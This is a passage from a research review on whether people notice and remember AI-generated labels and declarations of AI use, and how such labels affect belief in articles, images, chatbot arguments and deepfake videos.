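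In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) found that a label on a picture had a much weaker effect on what people remembered. They gave 2,870 British adults a real article about protests in California, from the news site The Conversation, with either a press agency's photograph or a closely matched picture from the image generator DALL·E. Some people saw the agency's credit or the caption "AI-generated image (created using OpenAI's DALL·E)", and the others saw neither. After deciding whether to request the site's newsletter, participants said whether the image had been AI-generated.

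| Picture | Share who said it was AI-generated |
|---|---|
| Real photograph, no credit | 47.2% |
| Real photograph, agency credit | 42.9% |
| AI picture, no label | 45.8% |
| AI picture, AI label | 51.6% |

People spent more than 90 seconds on the page on average, yet nearly half of those who had seen a picture with an AI label said a few minutes later that it was not AI-generated. Adena and colleagues call this poor recollection, but the question does not test memory alone. People who had not noticed the label could still judge the picture from what they remembered of it, and there was no "not sure" option.

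*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on chatbots that try to persuade people about policy. Of 494 participants who saw an AI label before the conversation, 97.8% recalled it at the end of the session. Of those who saw a different notice, which disclosed that the chatbot intended to persuade them, 79.1% recalled it. But 29.5% of the people who had seen no AI label also reported seeing one. Since 98% of that group knew they had been talking to a chatbot, many of them may have inferred that there must have been a label.

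Some people report notices they never saw, so the raw percentages overstate memory. A much simpler model related to the multinomial one can correct for this. In this model, a share *r* of people remember the notice and say "yes", and everyone else says "yes" as often as people who saw no notice (*g*). The share of "yes" answers among those who saw the notice is then *r* + (1 − *r*) × *g*, and solving for *r* gives the share who remembered.

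| Experiment | Where the notice was | "Yes" with notice | "Yes" without notice | Estimated share who remembered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* | Before the conversation | 97.8% | 29.5% | 97% |
| König and colleagues | Sentence below the text | 41.5% | 6.9% | 37% |
| Adena and colleagues | Caption with the picture | 51.6% | 45.8% | 11% |

These estimates are rough, because the three experiments used different questions and different participants. The 11% also depends on the assumption that everyone who remembered the caption believed it. But the gaps are too large for these differences to explain easily. The chatbot label came first and confirmed what people already knew, which made it easy to remember. The captions and notes appeared beside content that people had come to read or look at, and gave information they had little reason to wonder about.

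Neither the AI picture nor the label changed average demand for the newsletter, which stayed between 36.5% and 39.3%. But participants who believed the picture was AI-made were less likely to want the newsletter and rated the site lower, whichever picture they had seen. Belief was not randomly assigned, though, and readers who already distrusted the site may have been quicker to suspect AI.

König's participants also rarely mentioned that a chatbot had written the advice when they passed it on. Of the 569 people who drafted a usable WhatsApp message telling a friend what they had read, 17 mentioned AI. Roughly half of the 569 had seen no note, so the rate among those who could have known is nearer 6% than the reported 3%.

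### When an edited picture changes the memory

People can also lose track of where a memory came from when AI alters a record of something they saw. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024), including the eyewitness researcher Loftus, tested this in *Synthetic Human Memories*. They showed 200 people 24 images and, after an unrelated task, a second set. Depending on the group, the second set was the same images, AI-edited versions, AI-generated videos of the originals, or AI-generated videos of the edited versions. The edits added, removed or changed people, objects or surroundings, for instance by increasing the military presence in a scene.

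People who saw videos made from edited images reported 2.05 times as many false memories of the originals as people who saw the originals twice, and were 1.19 times as confident in them. Edited still images also increased false memories. When the edits changed people in the images, 45.3% of the memories that the video group reported were false.

A source question would probably help less here than in the eyewitness experiments, because both versions are pictures of the same scene, whereas those experiments paired a picture with a text. The experiment did not compare labelled edits with unlabelled ones, but a general notice such as "edited with AI" might not help much, because viewers would have to remember which detail had changed. The EU's labelling duty also does not apply to people who edit their own holiday photographs on a phone, although their own memories may be the ones that change.

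### Distrusted sources and the sleeper effect

For more than 70 years, psychologists have studied what happens to belief when people forget a reason for doubt. During the Second World War, Hovland and his colleagues measured American soldiers' opinions after an army propaganda film. The difference in opinion between soldiers who had seen the film and those who had not was larger after nine weeks than after five days. The researchers called this delayed gain the sleeper effect. They suspected that soldiers at first discounted the film because of its source, then forgot the source but remembered the message.

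In later experiments, messages from trustworthy sources lost influence over time, while those from untrustworthy sources held steady or gained slightly. Yet people could still name the untrustworthy source when asked. Hovland and Weiss therefore proposed in 1951 that people remember the source, but its link to the message weakens, so it no longer comes to mind with the topic.

The effect then proved hard to reproduce. Gillig and Greenwald (1974), in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, ran seven replications with a total of 656 people and did not find it. Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, ran a long series of experiments and found it mostly when the reason for doubt came after the message. They argued that the message and the reason for doubt act like two opposing messages, and that the one people receive last fades faster.

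*The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 data sets with an average delay of 18 days. People who had a reason to doubt the message became more persuaded over time, but only by a very small 0.08 of a standard deviation, and people who saw no message moved by the same amount. The paper therefore found no absolute sleeper effect, which requires a larger gain than that of people who saw no message. It found only a relative effect, because people who had a reason to trust the message became less persuaded by 0.21 of a standard deviation.

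Averages hide the effect of when readers learned the reason for doubt, which matters for labels. When the reason came after the message, persuasion grew by about 0.25 among readers who cared about the topic, knew a lot about it or read the message more than once. When the reason came first, persuasion did not grow under any of these conditions. In the 11 data sets with the necessary information, persuasion also grew less where more people remembered the reason for doubt. This fits the idea that memory for the source explains the growth, though 11 small data sets are limited evidence.

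*The continued influence effect and situation models* suggests why order matters. Readers who know from the start that a source is unreliable take that into account as they make sense of the events. If they learn it afterwards, it stays in memory as a separate fact, loosely linked to what they have already understood, and the link weakens. On this account, an AI label above an article should have a more lasting influence than one below it, such as König's note.

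The comparison with AI labels is imperfect, however, because a sleeper effect requires a reason for doubt strong enough to limit persuasion at first. Most of these experiments used sources that people had good grounds to distrust. König's participants rated the texts with the note only slightly less trustworthy than the texts without it (5.21 against 5.38 on a seven-point scale), and the difference was not statistically significant. If a label barely lowers belief, belief has little room to recover when people forget the label.

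### True and false tags a week later

*Timing matters when correcting fake news* (Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues, 2021) tested the timing of short fact-check tags more directly. In the study, 2,683 people rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false headlines from social media. Tags reading "true" or "false" appeared just before each headline, with it, or just after people had rated it. A control group saw no tags. A week later everyone rated the same headlines again without tags.

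| When the tag appeared | Change in misclassified headlines after a week, against no tags |
|---|---|
| Before the headline | 6.6% more in one experiment, 5.7% fewer in the other |
| With the headline | 8.6% fewer |
| After the headline | 25.3% fewer |

This need not contradict the research on the sleeper effect, in which doubts raised late are the ones that fade. The sleeper effect is a change in belief between two points in time, whereas Brashier and colleagues compared the groups' beliefs at the end. A late tag can lose some of its force and still leave people better informed than an early one. Brashier's participants had also given a rating before they saw the late tag, so the tag worked as feedback on their own answer, and people tend to remember such feedback. Somebody scrolling past a headline without judging it would probably gain less.

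Much of the advantage of tags shown after the headline came from true headlines. For false headlines, tags shown after or with the headline reduced belief by similar amounts, while tags shown before it did not reliably reduce belief. This last result is some evidence against the idea that an early warning changes how people process what follows.

Grady, Ditto and Loftus (*Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, 2021) tested false headlines over two weeks and got a different ranking. They invented three headlines, mixed them with 12 true ones, and told people that the invented ones were "entirely made up and false". Some people had to click through this warning before seeing the headline, some saw it beneath the headline, and some saw it only after rating the headline. The early warning worked very well at first. People who had clicked through it believed a false headline that suited their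 politics about 1.3 points less, on a five-point scale, than people who had not yet seen a warning.

Two weeks later most of that advantage had gone. Belief was slightly lower among people warned early than among those warned beneath the headline, but no different from belief among those warned afterwards. At the end of the study, people judged an average of 1.36 of the three invented headlines to be true. The study had no group without warnings, so it cannot show how much the warnings still helped. The loss is consistent with other findings, summarised in *Assessing How Fact-Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments*, that the effects of corrections often wear off within days or weeks.

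The memory results in this experiment resemble the false fame effect. Among people who had clicked through the early warning, those who remembered the headline better were more likely to believe it. They had apparently forgotten the warning, although Grady and colleagues did not ask about it. One participant in five also said they had seen at least one of the invented stories outside the survey, which was impossible. Their belief in the stories rose more than other people's, perhaps because a story seems better supported when it appears to come from two sources.

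### One notice at first exposure

Article 50(5) of the AI Act generally requires only one notice, at first exposure. For chatbots this seems adequate while the conversation lasts, since nearly everyone who saw a label in the persuasion experiment remembered it, and nearly everyone without one knew what they were talking to. Those participants had signed up for a study, though, and an automated caller with a convincing voice would be a harder case.

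For articles and pictures, one notice does much worse. By the estimates above, between a tenth and two fifths of people could still use it minutes later, even though they were paid to concentrate. Because the loss happens so early, a legal requirement to make notices "clear and distinguishable" matters more than any later reminder. A note in ordinary type below the text may meet a casual reading of that phrase, but most of König's readers did not retain it.

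Forgetting a notice would do no harm if it had already shaped what the reader believed. The sleeper research gives this some support, since people who knew a source's faults in advance did not become more persuaded by its message over time. Brashier's results for early tags suggest the opposite. The older experiments typically used messages of several hundred words, which gave readers time to weigh them against what they knew of the source, while Brashier's early tags preceded a single headline. A labelled article is closer in length to the messages in the older experiments. But "AI wrote this" gives readers less reason for doubt than "this source is dishonest" or "this story is false", so any lasting effect on belief is likely to be smaller than in either set of experiments.

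Showing the notice again when people use the information may help those who absorbed it the first time. In a 1953 experiment by Kelman and Hovland, some participants were reminded of the untrustworthy source just before the delayed test. According to the figures in Kumkale and Albarracín's review, agreement with the message fell by 0.21 of a standard deviation among these participants and rose by 0.11 among those without a reminder. Neither change was statistically significant, but the direction agrees with the false fame experiments. Even if a platform displayed the label again whenever somebody shared the article, it would not reach people like König's participants, who put the advice into their own words in an ordinary message to a friend.

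## Memory experiments with people who write with AI

Readers can remember an AI label only if someone attached one, and the person deciding whether to attach it may also have to rely on memory. For example, an organisation may ask an employee what a chatbot contributed to a text that the employee finished a week earlier without keeping notes.

### Ideas and sentences a week later

Zindulka and colleagues tested how well 184 adults in Britain and the United States could answer such a question. Each participant worked on eight practical problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. They noted five ideas per problem, in one to three words each, and then wrote a sentence about every idea. They used a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 mini for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, and did the rest alone. Some sentences therefore came entirely from the participant, some entirely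 from the chatbot, and some combined an idea from one with wording from the other.

About six days later, participants took a memory test that fewer than one in ten had expected. They saw their 40 sentences, without the original keywords, mixed with 20 sentences that were new to them. For each sentence, they said whether they remembered working on it. If so, they said whether they had come up with the idea "on my own" or "with AI support", and then did the same for the wording.

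| Who supplied the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence | Ideas participants called their own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% | 92.4% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% | 20.7% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% | 64.0% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% | 62.3% |

Only participants who recognised a sentence were asked whether its idea was their own or the chatbot's. Those were the only two possible answers, so anyone who was wrong about a chatbot's idea had claimed it as their own. When participants had put the chatbot's idea into their own words, they claimed the idea about 62% of the time.

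Forgetting alone cannot explain this figure, because people who remembered nothing and guessed at random would be right half the time. Those who had forgotten must have chosen "on my own" more often than not. For example, if participants remembered the source of a fifth of these ideas, they must have said they came up with 78% of the rest on their own. The most likely reason is that they recognised the sentence as theirs and assumed the idea was too.

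The last column of the table supports this explanation. In sentences they had written themselves, participants claimed as their own 92.4% of their ideas and 62.3% of the chatbot's, a d′ (the measure of sensitivity used for origin judgements) of about 1.1. In sentences the chatbot had written, they claimed 64.0% of their ideas and 20.7% of the chatbot's, a d′ of about 1.2. Participants could tell their own ideas from the chatbot's about equally well whoever had written the sentence, but they tended to credit the idea to the sentence's writer.

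Zindulka and colleagues conclude that mixed workflows are especially bad for memory, and suggest that people who have to rely on memory should do a task either entirely alone or entirely with AI. That would probably make declarations more accurate, but largely because people who infer the source of an idea from the source of its wording would then be right.

Participants did better on the sentences, which they had in front of them. More than half said that style had sometimes helped, including tone and the use of British or American English, so the test partly measured how well they could judge a text's origin from its style. Zindulka and colleagues argue that participants must have relied mainly on memory, since people who judge the origin of unfamiliar texts usually score little above 50%. But people presumably recognise their own writing more easily than a stranger's.

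Participants also overestimated their accuracy, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. These percentages are relative to the actual score, so someone who got 70% of the ideas right would have estimated about 78%. The comparison is rough because the actual score also counted the new sentences that participants correctly rejected. For chatbot ideas that participants had put in their own words, higher confidence in an answer went with slightly lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.09), so an employee's certainty would be no reason to believe the answer.

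### Working on someone else's idea

Psychologists have studied the human version of this error, unconscious plagiarism, since Brown and Murphy's experiments in 1989. Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, had groups of four students take turns suggesting unusual uses for a brick, a shoe, a paper clip and a button. The students then wrote down three improvements to some of the ideas, imagined others and did nothing with the rest. A week later they tried to list only the ideas they had suggested themselves.

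On average, students wrongly listed as their own about 1.4 of the 12 ideas from other people that they had improved for their own use. The averages were 0.5 for ideas they had only imagined and 0.3 for ideas they had not revisited. Improving an idea for an older person's use had the same effect, so fitting ideas to their own lives does not explain why the students claimed them. These rates are far below 62%, but the students had to recall ideas unprompted and could leave blanks, whereas Zindulka's participants had to choose one of two answers.

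Perfect and Stark explain the error with the source-monitoring framework. People take remembered mental effort as a sign that an idea is their own, and improving an idea requires much the same effort as having one. In their earlier work, people who imagined ideas that somebody else had already improved did not claim them more often, which suggests that the person's own effort matters rather than the richness of the idea. Writing a sentence about a chatbot's idea also takes effort. The error can also happen with a simple computer partner. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), people who had taken turns with a "computer partner" at finding words in puzzles later plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's participants had.

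People also mistakenly credit their own ideas to others. Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016), in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, found that people included their own ideas when recalling a partner's more often than they included the partner's ideas when recalling their own. They also describe an experiment in which this pattern reversed for ideas that people had improved. Zindulka's participants attributed 36% of their own ideas to the chatbot when it had written the sentence. An author who relies on memory may therefore declare AI help with an idea that was entirely their own.

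People may also forget that they worked on a passage at all. They generally remember information they produced better than information they only read, which psychologists call the generation effect. *The generation effect* (2007), a meta-analysis of 86 studies, put the advantage at 0.40 of a standard deviation. *The generation effect revisited* (McCurdy, Leach and Leshikar, 2017) adds that the advantage is robust for content but inconsistent for details such as the source. Zindulka's participants recognised an estimated 97.6% of the solutions they had produced alone, but only 87.9% of those for which the chatbot supplied both idea and sentence. People who declare their AI use from memory are therefore most likely to leave out the passages in which AI did the most.

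### What would differ in ordinary work

Participants in Zindulka's experiment could only paste the chatbot's output into the form and delete parts of it, so the researchers knew which text came from the chatbot but not whose idea it was. Somebody who steered the chatbot towards an idea they already had could reasonably have answered "on my own". In ordinary work people also rewrite what they paste, which probably makes false claims more common. Earlier research described in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) found that people feel more ownership of AI suggestions when they work them into a text by hand than when software inserts them.

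GPT-4.1 mini was already a small model when the study was done. Its successors write better and can imitate a user's style, which would remove some of the cues that helped participants tell who wrote the sentences. The sentences were also short, with a median of 26 words, and participants could easily have come up with many of the ideas themselves, such as promoting eco-friendly materials. Someone who spends a month writing a report with a chatbot has more memories to draw on, including their arguments with it and the suggestions they rejected.

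The participants received £23 for completing both parts and had little personal stake in the answers. A lawyer facing a judge would try harder, but that may not be enough. According to Perfect and Stark, people continued to claim other people's ideas as their own after improving them, even when researchers offered them money to avoid this error, and the error grew with delay.

Real documents also go through many more rounds of revision. *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, whose author typically revises a manuscript about 20 times, predicts that after repeated exchanges with a chatbot it may be hard to tell which wording is one's own. No experiment has tested this. It is also unclear how often people write up a chatbot's ideas in their own words, the combination that gave the worst result, but *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests that this is common. In interviews, 19 people watched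 replays of themselves writing with AI, and the researchers found that they had shifted from coming up with ideas to evaluating and elaborating on the AI's.

### People who remember and still do not credit the AI

Some writers know that AI wrote their text but don't credit it. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023), 30 people produced postcards from New York and uploaded them to a website with a free-text field for the author. They wrote one postcard themselves, and for the others they edited an AI text, chose one of three AI texts or accepted the one they were given. They felt that the AI postcards belonged mostly to the AI, but only six or seven of the 30 named AI as an author of each. They filled in the author field soon after producing the postcards, so they probably hadn't forgotten that AI was involved.

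A second experiment replaced the free-text field with a menu of possible authors, and 71 of 96 people named the AI. The menu probably helped by showing that AI was an acceptable answer, although this experiment also had different participants, none of whom had edited or chosen the text. When the researchers attributed a postcard to a human ghostwriter called Sasha, 79 of the 96 credited Sasha. Participants who saw no need to credit the AI often described it as a tool, like a word processor. In the first experiment, 17 of the 30 thought marking AI-assisted text should not be mandatory.

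An organisation that receives an incomplete declaration cannot tell whether the writer forgot something or chose to leave it out. A better form might reduce deliberate omissions, but even with a perfect form, honest writers would make the mistakes that Zindulka and colleagues found.

### Logging AI use as it happens

Software can record what a chatbot contributes while the writer works. Hoque, Mashiat and colleagues built one such system, HaLLMark, described in *The HaLLMark Effect* (2023). The system places a text editor beside GPT-4, saves every prompt and response, and highlights any text the writer pastes from a response. A pie chart shows how much of the document is AI-written, and clicking a highlighted passage brings up the prompt that produced it.

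Thirteen published creative writers each wrote one story with HaLLMark and one with an ordinary chatbot interface, with 20 minutes for each. AI-written text made up 3.5% of the HaLLMark stories and 13.7% of the chatbot stories, although the writers sent about as many prompts with each tool. Nine said HaLLMark made them more aware of the AI's help and encouraged them to evaluate it, and another said the highlighting and the pie chart encouraged changes to the AI-written text.

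The drop does not show that AI influenced the stories less, because when a writer rewrites a highlighted passage, HaLLMark removes the highlight and counts the words as the writer's own. The writer can mark the passage by hand as "AI-influenced", but this takes the same judgement that people get wrong in memory tests, though here they make it right away. Hoque and colleagues tried to detect such passages automatically, but found the methods too unreliable. A watermark in the chatbot's output would not identify them either, because it depends on words that the writer has replaced. Writers can still check the saved prompts to see who first raised an idea.

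The writers reported little extra effort, but they tested the system for only 20 minutes. Two wanted to be able to switch off the highlighting because it could become distracting. To keep a full record, writers would also have to write everything in the logging program, because HaLLMark does not record the use of a chatbot on a phone.

The loss of privacy is harder to reduce. A log contains abandoned drafts, half-formed questions and anything confidential in the prompts. One writer feared that readers would nitpick a fully transparent text, and another did not want readers to reduce a story to a percentage. Hoque and colleagues warn that publishers might use such a tool for surveillance. Their tool lets writers edit the record, which protects the writers but makes the log weak evidence in a dispute. If writers kept the log to themselves and consulted it when filling in a declaration, they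 would avoid much of this exposure and could still correct honest mistakes.

### Journals, courts and newsrooms

Scientific journals ask authors to declare AI use, usually with little effect. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found that 70% of 5,114 journals had AI policies, most of which required disclosure. Yet only 76 of 75,000 papers published since 2023 explicitly disclosed AI use. Forgetting cannot explain so few disclosures, because authors who no longer remember which sentences came from a chatbot still know they used one.

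Disclosure is much more common at some computer science conferences. According to *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026), 64% of submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR and 40% of papers at the language-processing conference EMNLP contained a statement. But 95 ICLR submissions used an identical statement, which gives little information about what AI did in any of them. Almost half of the ICLR statements also listed tasks for which the authors had not used AI. Such claims are risky when authors make them from memory, because whether AI contributed ideas is the judgement that Zindulka's participants got wrong most often.

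Declarations of AI use become less reliable when institutions request them late. Zindulka and colleagues note that journals may ask about manuscripts written before the rules existed, and that courts may ask lawyers months after a filing which parts AI generated. They cite *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case in which lawyers relied on court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. For a court, though, the most important question may be whether the cited decisions exist, which a clerk can check without relying on anyone's memory.

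The EU's labelling duty for newsrooms concerns text, so memory for sentences matters more to them than memory for ideas. Zindulka's participants claimed about 11% of the chatbot's sentences as their own when the idea was also the chatbot's, and 20% when the idea was theirs. At those rates, a reporter asked a week later about 20 chatbot sentences would wrongly claim two to four of them. A publishing system that saves every version can show whether an article changed after the editor approved it, but it can identify a change as AI-generated only if the reporter used a chatbot connected to it.

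## Experiments that label a single message

A correct AI label may not change what a reader believes, even if the reader sees it. The cleanest way to test this is to show everyone the same message and vary only the stated author. Participants are randomly assigned to read that an AI wrote it, that a human wrote it, or nothing about who wrote it. Because the words are identical, any reliable difference in belief must come from the label.

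Comparing an AI label with a human label measures how people regard the two kinds of author. Comparing an AI label with no label is closer to what a labelling law does, since the law adds a notice to content that would otherwise have none. Experiments that use a single message cannot show how labels affect the way people judge the unlabelled items around it.

### Policy arguments with three possible authors

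Gallegos, Shani and colleagues ran this experiment on 1,601 Americans in July 2024 (*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, 2025). GPT-4o wrote an argument on each of four policies: geoengineering, drug imports, pay for college athletes and the liability of social media platforms. The researchers chose topics on which few people have firm views, so that the messages had a chance to persuade. Each person read one argument and rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after. The labels credited the text to "an expert AI model" or to a human policy expert.

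Among people shown the AI label, 94.6% believed it, as did 89.3% of those shown the human label. (The paper's abstract gives 94.6% for both labels together.) Among people who saw no label, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. The arguments raised support by 9.74 points on average, and the labels made little difference to that.

| Comparison | Difference in support, in points | 95% confidence interval |
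|---|---|---|
| AI label against no label | +0.11 | −1.73 to 1.96 |
| AI label against human label | −1.04 | −2.89 to 0.80 |
| AI label against no label, without those who disbelieved their label | −0.09 | −1.96 to 1.78 |
| AI label against human label, without those who disbelieved their label | −1.82 | −3.74 to 0.10 |

The interval in the first row is consistent with a loss of at most about 1.7 points, less than a fifth of the message's persuasive effect. The comparison with a human expert is less conclusive. Once the researchers left out people who disbelieved their label, the interval only just included zero, and older readers responded about three points worse to the AI label than to the human one. Some readers may therefore slightly prefer a human expert, but adding an AI label to an unlabelled message did not detectably weaken it. The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate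 people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

Gallegos and colleagues suggest that the type of argument matters. Their messages relied on facts and expert endorsements, which may be convincing no matter who writes them, while a personal story might lose more of its force if readers learned that a machine had invented it. The label's description of the AI as "expert" may also have helped the messages persuade, and no labelling law requires such a description.

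*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested the EU's plain label on a chatbot that argued for policies. Support rose by 12.6 points without the label and by 13.1 with it. An equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is small enough to disregard, ruled out any effect of the label larger than 3.7 points. But almost everyone knew without the label that they were talking to a chatbot, so it gave them no new information. A notice disclosing that the chatbot intended to persuade them did reduce persuasion. People may therefore discount a message more when they learn its motive than when they learn its author.

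### A news article that seemed less accurate

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, did find an effect on judged accuracy. In mid-2024 they showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence" and a round "AI" icon. The participants came from a panel recruited from randomly drawn postal addresses, so they represent the public better than Gallegos and colleagues' volunteers from a survey website.

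The label lowered judged accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, or 4.1% of the scale's range. It lowered interest in learning more about the policy by 3.2% of the range. It did not change support for basic income or general concern about misinformation.

In both experiments the label left support for the policy unchanged, and the results differ only on accuracy. The labels' wording could explain the difference, since "ChatGPT" may inspire less confidence than "an expert AI model". Sample size could also explain it. Wang and colleagues had 1,898 readers with the label and 1,963 without it, while Gallegos and colleagues had about 530 in each group, too few to be sure of detecting a small drop.

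It is less obvious why people who trust an article less would support its policy just as much. Wang and colleagues reason that accuracy and interest ratings are immediate reactions, while support for basic income rests on political views that one article hardly changes. That may be right, but it cannot explain the American result, because those readers changed their views by almost ten points. Wang and colleagues also asked about support only once, after people had read the article, so they can't tell whether it persuaded anybody. If it didn't, the label could not have made it less persuasive.

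A simpler explanation is that the accuracy penalty was too small to change persuasion measurably. If an article that seems 4% less accurate also loses 4% of its power to persuade, the 9.74-point effect in the American experiment would have fallen by 0.4 of a point, far too little for the researchers to detect.

The British average probably includes many people who never noticed the label. König's experiment put a similar note below the text, and only 41.5% of participants later said that the text had named its author. If the same share noticed the label on the basic income article, judged accuracy fell by about 0.4 points among those who noticed it.

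The penalty also depended on familiarity with AI. Before the article, half of the participants read a short explanation of generative AI and its use in journalism. Wang and colleagues' estimates imply a penalty of roughly 0.24 points without the explanation and 0.08 with it, although they had expected the explanation to increase the penalty. They suggest that the explanation made AI seem normal. If so, the penalty may have shrunk since 2024, when 53% of the people they asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI.

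### What readers assume about an AI author

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, looked for the cause of the penalty in two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, Americans rated 16 headlines, half true and half false, some written by people and some by ChatGPT. An AI label lowered the ratings by 2.66 percentage points, and a "false" label lowered them by 9.33 points.

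The AI label had a similar effect on true and false headlines, and on human-written headlines that the researchers deliberately mislabelled. So readers were reacting to the label, not to the headlines themselves.

In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants what "AI-generated" meant. Ratings dropped by 0.08 points on a six-point scale when the definition was that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, about the same as the 0.10-point drop among people who saw the label without a definition. There was no reliable drop when the definition was that AI had written a first draft from a journalist's sources or had only polished a journalist's text. Readers who are given no definition therefore seem to assume that nobody was supervising the AI.

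Altay and Gilardi call this assumption unrealistic, because large news organisations mostly use AI under human supervision. It is closer to the truth under the EU's rules, which don't require publishers to label AI text that somebody has properly reviewed and taken responsibility for. Some extra doubt about a labelled article may then be justified. Suppose one claim in twenty is wrong in edited articles and one in ten in unreviewed AI articles. A reader who learns that an article is unreviewed AI text should lower their confidence in a claim from 95% to 90%. None of these experiments measured real error rates, so they cannot show whether a drop of a few points is too large or too small.

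In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people a story of about 200 words with a human label, an AI label or no author line. The label did not reliably change how creative, original or enjoyable people found the story. But people who saw the human label thought it had taken far longer to write, 148 minutes on average.

Labels can affect the person who discloses AI use as well as the content. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. One creator LeeYouk interviewed had not disclosed small AI edits to magazine images, and worried that viewers would see a label, assume AI had made the whole post and scroll past. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) cites evidence that engagement can fall on labelled posts. Creators therefore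 have a reason to leave labels off, although users say they want them on all AI content.

Labelling mistakes matter because people respond to the label. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain activity of 30 people who looked at real and AI-made faces with correct labels, wrong labels or none. Brain responses varied with the label but were similar for real and AI-made faces. The researchers conclude that viewers have little basis for rejecting a wrong label, which goes too far. Some viewers may well have noticed the mismatch, because the researchers had picked AI faces that an earlier group reliably recognised as artificial, and wrong labels produced a response that they associate with re-evaluating the face.

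### A label that helped false posts

In Lin and Zhang's *Visible sources and invisible risks* (2026), an AI label made false claims more believable. In spring 2024, 433 people in China rated eight short posts about food safety and disease prevention that GPT-4 had written in the style of the social network Weibo. Four were accurate and four repeated debunked rumours. Some posts, chosen at random for each person, carried a red notice at the top saying that the content "was detected as being generated by AI".

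The notice lowered the credibility of the accurate posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised that of the false ones. This narrowed the credibility gap between them, which a label meant to help people spot falsehoods should widen.

Lin and Zhang argue that people see machines as objective, which makes false claims that sound factual seem more credible. When a post explains something correctly, they argue, readers miss the expertise and accountability of a human author. Another explanation is that the label made people less sure of their own judgement. The researchers had selected accurate posts that people already found credible and false posts that people already doubted, so a loss of confidence would push both sets of ratings towards the middle. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

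The finding conflicts with that of Altay and Gilardi, whose label lowered belief in true and false headlines alike. Lin and Zhang point out that attitudes to AI are more favourable in China than in Western countries, and in their experiment people with more negative attitudes penalised the accurate posts more heavily. The wording may also have contributed, because readers could take "detected" to mean that somebody had checked whether the post was true, when the label concerned only its origin. Chinese platforms must now show a similar notice on content they suspect is synthetic. Lin and Zhang propose adding a warning that nobody has verified the information, but they have not tested it. The experiment used only eight posts on two topics, so the reversal needs replication before anyone bases policy on it.

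### Knowing that a video is fake and believing it anyway

Knowing that AI wrote a policy argument does little to help people judge whether it is sound, but AI generation matters much more for a video of a confession, which is worthless as evidence if the person never confessed. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether people disregard such a video once they know it is fake.

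In two experiments, Americans watched a fictional official, John Carter, apparently admit on hidden camera that he had taken a bribe. In a third, British participants watched a vegan influencer apparently confess to eating meat. Some people first read a warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". In the second experiment, others read only a general reminder that deepfakes exist. Everyone then rated the person's guilt and whether the video was fake, on scales from −3 to +3 with "impossible to say" in the middle, and explained their answers in their own words.

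The table gives the share of viewers who judged the person guilty because of the video's content. The last column was calculated by subtraction from the published counts.

| Experiment | Background noise hid the confession | Deepfake, no warning | Warned, thought the video was fake | Warned, not convinced it was fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe, first experiment | 12.0% | – | 53.8% | 52% |
| Bribe, second experiment | 10.4% | 86.5% | 44.7% | 74% |
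| Eating meat | – | 87.5% | 50.0% | 65% |

Across the three experiments, 64 of the 129 warned viewers who thought the video was fake still relied on it. The warnings did help. In the second experiment, the specific warning removed about 60% of the video's effect on average guilt ratings, which were 2.14 without a warning, 0.62 with the specific warning and −0.29 when noise hid the confession. The remaining belief was also weak, since the convinced viewers' average ratings were between "impossible to say" and "maybe yes".

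The main doubt about this result is that John Carter is fictional. Some participants may have called him guilty in the way that filmgoers call a character guilty, without believing that the events were real. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they cannot rule this out, although no participant's written reasons suggested it.

Other work suggests that the effect extends beyond one set of videos. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, ran two experiments with 1,250 British participants each. People read about a hit-and-run crash, and most then watched a deepfake witness name a local politician as the driver. A warning that the content was "likely to be false" reduced belief in his guilt, but the belief remained stronger than among people who saw no video. In the second experiment, the researchers also introduced the witness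 as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. Together, the warning and this introduction removed only about half of the video's effect. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes similar research in which deepfakes reduced support for politicians even among viewers who suspected a fake.

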